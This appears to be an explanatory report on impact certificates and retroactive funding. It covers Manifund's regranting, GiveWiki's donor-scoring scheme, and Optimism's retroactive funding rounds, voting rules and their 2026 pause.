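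Manifund's smaller experiments had similar trouble. In one, Manifund paid $16,000 to 12 projects by members of the Manifold community, but the best of them had received no money from investors in advance. The team concluded that a simple prize would have worked as well. An essay contest with the newsletter ChinaTalk attracted no investors.

### GiveWiki's donor score

After dropping certificates, GoodX used GiveWiki to reward early backers with reputation instead of payment. Backers made ordinary donations to AI safety projects, and evaluators later scored the results. GiveWiki then calculated a score for each donor based on how early they gave, how much they gave, and how well the projects turned out. The more successful a donor's past choices, the more weight their new donations carried in GiveWiki's recommendations to everyone else. Securities law didn't apply because nobody bought or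 sold anything.

GiveWiki's example has two projects with three donors each. Alex gives to Antiviral Algae on the first day, Avery on the second, and Ash on the third, but Ash gives a lot. Ryan, Rowan and River back Rainwater Refinement in the same pattern. The evaluators later give Antiviral Algae 200 points and Rainwater Refinement 100. Suppose, for illustration, that the largest donor gets 45% of a project's points, the earliest gets 35%, and the other gets 20%:

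| Donor | Project | Why they score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | Antiviral Algae | Gave the most | 90 |
| Alex | Antiviral Algae | Gave first | 70 |
| River | Rainwater Refinement | Gave the most | 45 |
| Avery | Antiviral Algae | In between | 40 |
| Ryan | Rainwater Refinement | Gave first | 35 |
| Rowan | Rainwater Refinement | In between | 20 |

In GiveWiki's version, too, Ash comes first and Alex second. Someone who had backed both projects would get the sum of two scores.

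This is much simpler than an auction, but it has weaknesses. Ash ranks first partly because Ash has more money, which is little evidence of good judgment. Donors could also register old donations, entering the successes and leaving out the failures. Charities could veto false entries, but a veto can't add missing ones. And if failed projects don't lower a donor's score, donors could climb the ranking by giving early to as many projects as possible.

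GoodX planned three phases:

1. Donors and "project scouts" back projects, and GoodX pays evaluators to score the results. The platform had 46 projects when Drescher presented it in 2023.
2. Once there are more than 100 active users a month, GoodX introduces a play currency called impact credits, and the highest-scoring donors use it to act as evaluators themselves.
3. If GoodX can solve the legal problems, people trade the credits for dollars, for-profit investors join, and large buyers such as governments place standing orders, as in a market for carbon credits.

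GiveWiki had therefore only postponed Ivan's role. Until the third phase, a scout's reward was influence over other people's donations. At first 38 donors with a combined budget of $391,000 said they wanted to use the recommendations, and later about 50 donors with $614,401. These donors hadn't handed over the money or promised to follow the advice, and GiveWiki told scouts that they would probably influence where less than 10% of it went. GiveWiki had 14 scouts at that point and needed 100 users for phase two. It's unclear whether it ever got that far.

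### Regranting and the 2026 verdict

After the auctions in the 2023 round, Manifund had nothing to do for six months while the founders worked. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of the FTX Future Fund, suggested that Manifund revive the fund's regranting and introduced it to a donor. Manifund has run AI safety regranting every year since. In 2024 it planned to give six experts about $1.6m to distribute, around thirty times what investors had put into that year's certificates.

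Manifund and GiveWiki were therefore both looking for small, new AI safety projects that were hard for a large foundation to check. GiveWiki even called its scouts "regrantors," and noted that nobody had to appoint them. But the two probably didn't compete much for donors. Manifund's regranting relied on large donors who let experts spend their money, while GiveWiki's donors had about $12,000 each on average and made their own decisions. A project could use both sites. If they competed for anything, it was for the time of people who know the field well enough to pick projects early, and Manifund could offer those people a budget.

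Manifund's best example of early funding is a regrant. In August 2023 four people, including Abramovitch and Weinberg, gave $143,000 through regranting to Timaeus, a new AI safety research group. Timaeus later merged with another organization, Resolution, which received $160m from the foundation Coefficient Giving. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* argues that this grant alone makes all its regranting worthwhile. If donors had received shares, the $143,000 stake would have grown 53-fold to $7.6m, more than the $5.2m Manifund had regranted in total.

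Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* explains that this calculation treats each year's donations as one funding round and assumes that the group would have sold the same fraction of its shares every year. The calculation also measures success by how much money a later funder gave, and that money is mostly a bet on future work. Still, certificates were meant to reward this sort of early find, and the regrantors made it without any prospect of a payout.

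By spring 2024 Manifund hadn't found a case where certificates led to better funding decisions. In 2026 one of its founders offered to lead a session on impact markets at a conference that Christiano and Alexander attended, and nobody signed up. *What happened to impact markets* concludes that small tests weren't worth the complication, because people with the skills of a good startup investor are scarce and coordinating them is expensive.

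GoodX originally argued that certificates would help projects too small for a foundation to check, but Manifund found that certificates have high fixed costs of their own. A large market could spread those costs over thousands of small projects, which may be why the founder still calls impact markets the best known way to coordinate philanthropy at scale. A small test could not show whether that is true.

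For now, Manifund suggests that founders start ordinary companies. Under existing law, early backers can then buy normal shares, and a foundation can pay the company a prize for good work. Since many AI safety groups are already nonprofits, Manifund also wants to demonstrate impact markets with play money, much as GoodX had planned for GiveWiki's second phase.

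## Who judges and pays later: Optimism's funding rounds

GoodX and Manifund both struggled to find anyone who would commit to paying for results. Optimism had the money from the start. It earns fees from transactions on its blockchain network. The network needs software, research and teaching materials that anyone can use for free, so the people who produce them often have nobody to charge. Optimism pays these people afterwards, on the principle that "impact = profit", meaning that they should earn as much as their work was worth to the network.

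Optimism reserved 859m OP, a fifth of the initial supply of its digital token, for retroactive funding, according to its *Budget Board Proposal for Retro Funding for Season 8*.

### The token market that Optimism left out

Matuschak's *Retroactive public goods funding* explains that the 2021 proposal by Optimism and Buterin left open how its "results oracle," the body that judges finished projects, would hand out the money. Experts could draw up a list of projects and amounts. Or the oracle could create a token for each project, give the tokens to the people who did the work, and promise to buy them back at a minimum price. Suppose the oracle offers $1 per token, and a trader expects it to offer $3 next year because more people will be using the software. The trader might buy tokens from the developers for $2 each now. This trader does much the same job as Ivan Investor, and the market price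 becomes a forecast of how the judges will value the project.

Optimism's rounds used the list. They had no tokens for individual projects, so developers had to support themselves until the award arrived.

Buterin (2021), in *Review of Optimism retro funding round 1*, gave the example of a 20-year-old developer choosing between a $100,000 salary and unpaid work on free software. The unpaid work has a 50% chance of a retroactive reward and a 30% chance of leading to a good job. If the judges ignore how well people have done elsewhere, the developer ends up with nothing 35% of the time. If they favor people who haven't succeeded elsewhere, this falls to 20%. Buterin therefore supported a slight preference for projects without a business model, though he warned that applicants might start to hide their wealth. There would be less need for the preference if the developer could sell shares to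 an investor with small stakes in many projects, who would hardly care whether the risk was 35% or 20%.

Optimism hoped investors would turn up anyway. But Optimism's *RetroPGF2* (2023), a review of the second round, reported that many recipients expressed surprise at their awards, and concluded that the cycle of early investment and later reward "has not taken shape yet." People who didn't expect a reward can't have done the work to get it, which was also true of the older posts in GoodX's contest.

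### Twenty-two voters and a square root

In the first round, 22 people called badgeholders divided $1m among 58 projects in October 2021. They used quadratic voting, in which each badgeholder spread a fixed number of votes over the projects. A project's score was the sum of the square roots of the votes it got from each badgeholder, and each project received money in proportion to its score.

Suppose there are three badgeholders with 100 votes each, and two projects, a compiler and a tutorial. Two badgeholders give 64 votes to the compiler and 36 to the tutorial. The other gives all 100 to the compiler. The compiler scores 8 + 8 + 10 = 26 and the tutorial scores 6 + 6 = 12, so the compiler gets 26/38 of the money. Optimism changed the rule in later rounds, and the same ballots would then have given different results (ignoring the third round's minimum number of votes):

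| Rule | A project's score | Compiler | Tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic (Round 1) | Sum of the square roots of its votes | 68% | 32% |
| Buterin's suggested change | The square of that sum | 82% | 18% |
| Mean (Round 2) | Average of its votes | 76% | 24% |
| Median (Round 3) | Middle vote among those who voted for it | 64% | 36% |

Buterin suggested the change because he thought the formula made the awards too similar. The top project received only three times as much as the 25th.

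He also thought that the winners were somewhat better than those in a comparable round run by Gitcoin, where many people gave to promising new projects. That could be because it's easier to agree on what was useful than on what will be, which is the basic idea of retroactive funding. But as Buterin pointed out, the difference could just as well be because Optimism's judges were a small group of specialists.

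Hindsight also does little to help a judge who can't understand the result. Buterin's example was ethereum.cn, a site that translates technical articles into Chinese. To tell whether it was excellent, mediocre or a scam, a badgeholder needed to read Chinese and know the Chinese Ethereum community, and almost none of the 22 did. Buterin saw a problem with adding more specialists, because each project might then have one to five voters who understood it, but everyone else would still vote on it.

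### Ninety seconds per project

In March 2023, 69 badgeholders divided 10m OP among 195 projects. The median badgeholder voted for 30 of them, but a single vote was enough for a project to receive funding, so all 195 did. The most consistent complaint was that there were too many projects to review.

The third round, at the end of 2023, had 643 projects. Optimism's *RetroPGF 3* (2024) reports that the median badgeholder spent 16 hours on the round, or about 90 seconds per project for anyone who looked at them all. Before the vote, reviewers had rejected 967 applications for spam and other violations. Optimism's *Announcing RetroPGF Round 3 Recipients* (2024) lists 501 winners, who shared 30m OP.

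This time each award depended on the median vote, as in Manifund's 2023 round, and a project needed votes from at least 17 badgeholders to get anything. The minimum gave applicants a bad incentive to write to every badgeholder, since a project with 16 votes needed one more from anybody. A project that already had plenty of votes was better off getting more only from its fans, since a lukewarm vote would pull down the median. In a small poll, badgeholders reported an average of more than 15 private messages from applicants. Some badgeholders called the round a popularity contest, and others described their own method as "spray and pray."

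The awards were again fairly equal. A recipient in the top 1% got about 300,000 OP and the median recipient 45,000. This left large teams with the least per person. Protocol Guild, a group of more than 100 Ethereum developers, received the largest award, 660,000 OP, or about 6,000 per developer. The 112 people who applied as individuals averaged 15,000. The fifth of applications running on Optimism that earned the network the most in fees received only 5% of the OP awarded to such applications, which is hard to reconcile with "impact = profit."

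Some developers objected to the incentive itself. In the second round, the Optimism Foundation proposed rewarding a list of people for work on EIP-4844, an upgrade to Ethereum. One developer asked whether he should now choose his tasks based on what Optimism was likely to pay for. In theory, retroactive rewards are supposed to influence what people work on, but Ethereum's developers had their own priorities and didn't all want Optimism to change them.

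### Two tests of the voting rules

*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which received some funding from the Optimism Foundation, examines how badgeholders and projects could cheat. Under quadratic voting, badgeholders can gain by trading votes. Suppose two of them have 100 votes each and different favorites. If each votes only for their own favorite, each project's score rises by √100 = 10. If both split their votes evenly between the two projects, each project's score rises by √50 + √50, or about 14.1, which is 41% more.

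A single vote can change the median a lot when few people vote. If a project has four votes of 0 and four of 100, the mean and the median are both 50. One more vote of 0 lowers the mean to about 44 and the median to 0.

Yu and colleagues then simulated 10,000 rounds with 133 voters and 374 projects, and scored how far each attack changed the awards. When projects colluded, the score was about 0.25 under quadratic voting and over 9,000 under the mean and the median. The paper recommends quadratic voting, with a changing group of voters so that they have less reason to trade favors.

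That gap probably exaggerates the difference between the rules. A score above 9,000 under the paper's formula means the colluding projects took roughly half or more of all the money. Under the mean, they can do that only if their supporters cast about half of all the votes. The simulated attack must therefore have been far larger than a deal between a few friendly teams.

*A Social Choice Analysis of Optimism's Retroactive Project Funding* (Briman, Talmon and colleagues, 2025) checked the rules against seven general criteria, such as whether extra support can hurt a project and whether a voter can gain by voting dishonestly. The mean met five, quadratic voting met two, and the third round's median met none. Extra support could hurt a project in the third round because the median left out badgeholders who gave the project nothing. If two badgeholders give it 40 and 60, the median is 50. If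 a third gives it 10, the median falls to 40.

Medians don't usually add up to the budget, so Optimism had to scale them, which lets voters gain by exaggerating. Briman and colleagues recommend a rule called "moving phantoms," which adds made-up votes to each project's real ones and adjusts the made-up votes until the medians add up to the budget exactly. Voters then can't bring the result closer to their ideal division of the budget by voting for a different one.

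Yu and colleagues favor quadratic voting, based on how much damage a few particular attacks did. It fails most of the criteria used by Briman and colleagues, who asked whether a rule could ever fail. But a better voting rule wouldn't have helped much with the badgeholders' main complaint, which was that they couldn't evaluate the projects.

### Voting on metrics and algorithms

In the fourth round, in the summer of 2024, badgeholders stopped voting on projects. Cervone explains in *Retroactive public goods funding* that badgeholders instead chose how much weight to give to 16 metrics, and a formula applied the weights to about 200 projects. This round was only for applications running on Optimism's network, where most activity leaves a public record.

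Carl Cervone co-founded Open Source Observer, which supplied the data. Cervone (2024) reported in *Lessons learned from two years of Retroactive Public Goods Funding* that badgeholders found this much easier. The top projects got far more than the rest, and voters generally thought this was fair. But the metrics couldn't capture quality, and they worked badly for some of the newest kinds of application.

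The fifth round went back to voting on projects, but each badgeholder saw only one category of 20 to 30 projects. The awards were again spread very evenly. Cervone explained that many badgeholders want to give something to everyone who has helped, and few will give more than 10% to anyone. A small project might end up with 1–2% and a large one with 3–5%. The large one would do better to split into five small ones, which together could get 5–10%.

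This explanation seems better than Buterin's. Awards were flat under the square-root rule, the mean and the median, so the formula can't have been the main cause.

The fifth round also compared experts with non-experts, and the two groups chose different projects and divided the money differently. According to Cervone's notes, about 80% of the voters who answered a survey preferred the experts' results after seeing both. Optimism could therefore have kept human judges and picked them more carefully, but it chose to rely mainly on data.

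In 2025 badgeholders voted on whole scoring algorithms. Cervone, posting as cerv1.eth in *Retro Funding S7*, offered three for the applications category. They used deposits, transactions, fees and active users, and compared each period with the one before. For two imaginary projects, the comparison of deposits would look like this:

| Deposits last month | Deposits this month | Adoption | Growth | Retention |
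|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $14m | $14m | $4m | $10m |
| $14m | $10m | $10m | $0 | $10m |

The Superscale algorithm favored adoption, Acceleratooor favored growth, and Goldilocks favored retention. Badgeholders could approve more than one. Goldilocks won with 53 approvals, against 36 for Superscale and 16 for Acceleratooor. The choice may have made little difference to the biggest projects, because in a trial on older data the finance applications Aave and Aerodrome ranked in the top three under all three algorithms.

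Algorithms let Optimism pay every month, and developers could see in advance what would count. Optimism accepted that people would try to manipulate any metric that earned them money, and planned to keep changing the metrics. But frequent changes would again make the rewards harder to predict.

### Did the rewards change anything?

Optimism's *Retro Funding 2025* admits that at the end of 2024 it lacked "sufficient evidence that rewards have caused significant ecosystem growth." A developer of popular programming tools told Optimism that the rounds were too infrequent and the amounts too unpredictable to rely on. Someone from Velodrome, one of the network's most successful finance projects, said that application builders didn't see the funding as a significant factor.

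Some evidence points the other way. One recipient in the third round said the money let him work full-time on Optimism, and 19 projects applied in all of the first three rounds. Cervone found that the number of developers at funded projects rose after the third round, even compared with cryptocurrency projects that had never received an award. But badgeholders had picked projects they already thought successful, and these might have grown faster anyway. Activity on funded applications also rose, but so did activity across similar networks.

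The clearest sign that projects responded to the funding is that over 50 of them made their code public to apply for the fourth round. Cervone wondered whether they would keep working in public or had only wanted to qualify.

### Links to Hypercerts and GoodX

Before this work, Cervone had helped announce the first use of hypercerts in Gitcoin's grants. His team then advised Optimism from the second round on, built the data for its metrics, and implemented the 2025 algorithms. Optimism supported the team in return, with a grant to Open Source Observer and, in the sixth round, two awards: 88,000 OP for reports and analysis, and 36,000 OP for its data infrastructure. Cervone thought the infrastructure took much more effort than the reports and analysis, and complained that badgeholders were rewarding the most visible work. He had an obvious interest in the program, but he was also one of the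 people who pressed hardest for proof that it worked.

Optimism's model spread to organizations close to Hypercerts. Filecoin, a data storage network created by Protocol Labs, held its own retroactive round and gave nearly 200,000 of its tokens to 99 projects. Gitcoin took over one of the voting sites from Optimism's third round and turned it into free software for other communities.

GoodX had less to do with Optimism. Drescher cited Optimism in 2023 as a model of retroactive funding, but GoodX and Optimism don't seem to have run any project together. Optimism's badgeholders finished dividing their 10m OP a few weeks before GoodX explained why it had dropped certificates. That money couldn't have made up for GoodX's lack of funders, because it was for work that helped Optimism and Ethereum.

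### The cut, the pause and the reserve

Optimism had budgeted 16m OP for its 2025 awards in Season 7, one of its half-yearly governance periods. That July, its Budget Board first proposed 87m OP for the following year, worth about $47m at the time. GFX Labs, a company active in Optimism's governance, replied that the board should have to show that the awards were a better use of the tokens than destroying them. A week later the board proposed 20m OP for Season 8 alone, and it later settled on at most 5m.

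The board's reasons were poor market conditions and the lack of proof that the funding worked. A contributor who had argued for the 5m limit added that the method itself makes proof difficult, because a payment for past work can't have caused that work. The expectation of payment might have caused it, but Optimism had no good way to measure that.

In January 2026, Optimism's *Season 9* (2026) announced that the program would stop for at least 12 months. Optimism now wanted to focus on business customers and its core software, which it described as the main public good it provides. It also concluded that coordinating many separate teams was inefficient and didn't make the network more decentralized where it mattered. About 775m OP remained in the reserve, and Optimism's *Guide to Season 9* (2026) promised a proposal that season to use some or all of it for other purposes.

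The season ended in June without any more rounds. Optimism's *Governance Update #12* then suspended the Citizens' House, the voting chamber badgeholders had belonged to, for the "indefinite future." Participation was low and falling, and Optimism thought its new business customers could protect their interests in other ways, such as running the software themselves.

The promised proposal doesn't seem to have appeared. Optimism's *Collective Year 4 Budget Update and Year 5 Budget Outlook*, on its forum by early August 2026, reports that 777.6m OP, or 90.5% of the original allocation, remains for future retroactive rewards. It's unclear what happened to the 5m OP for Season 8. The update reports no new rounds that year, but total commitments had risen by exactly 5m since June 2025, from 76.4m to 81.4m. Optimism attributes the final total to the last payments for Season 7.

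In August 2026 Optimism moved 546.9m OP into a new Strategic Ecosystem Fund, but Optimism's ballot shows that those tokens came from a separate allocation for airdrops, which are tokens given free to users. The fund pays for partnerships and incentives that bring business to the network. Some voters asked for more public information about the spending. In *Re-designating the User Airdrop Allocation as the Strategic Ecosystem Fund*, the Foundation agreed to publish yearly totals but not the terms of individual deals, saying that disclosing them would weaken its position in negotiations.
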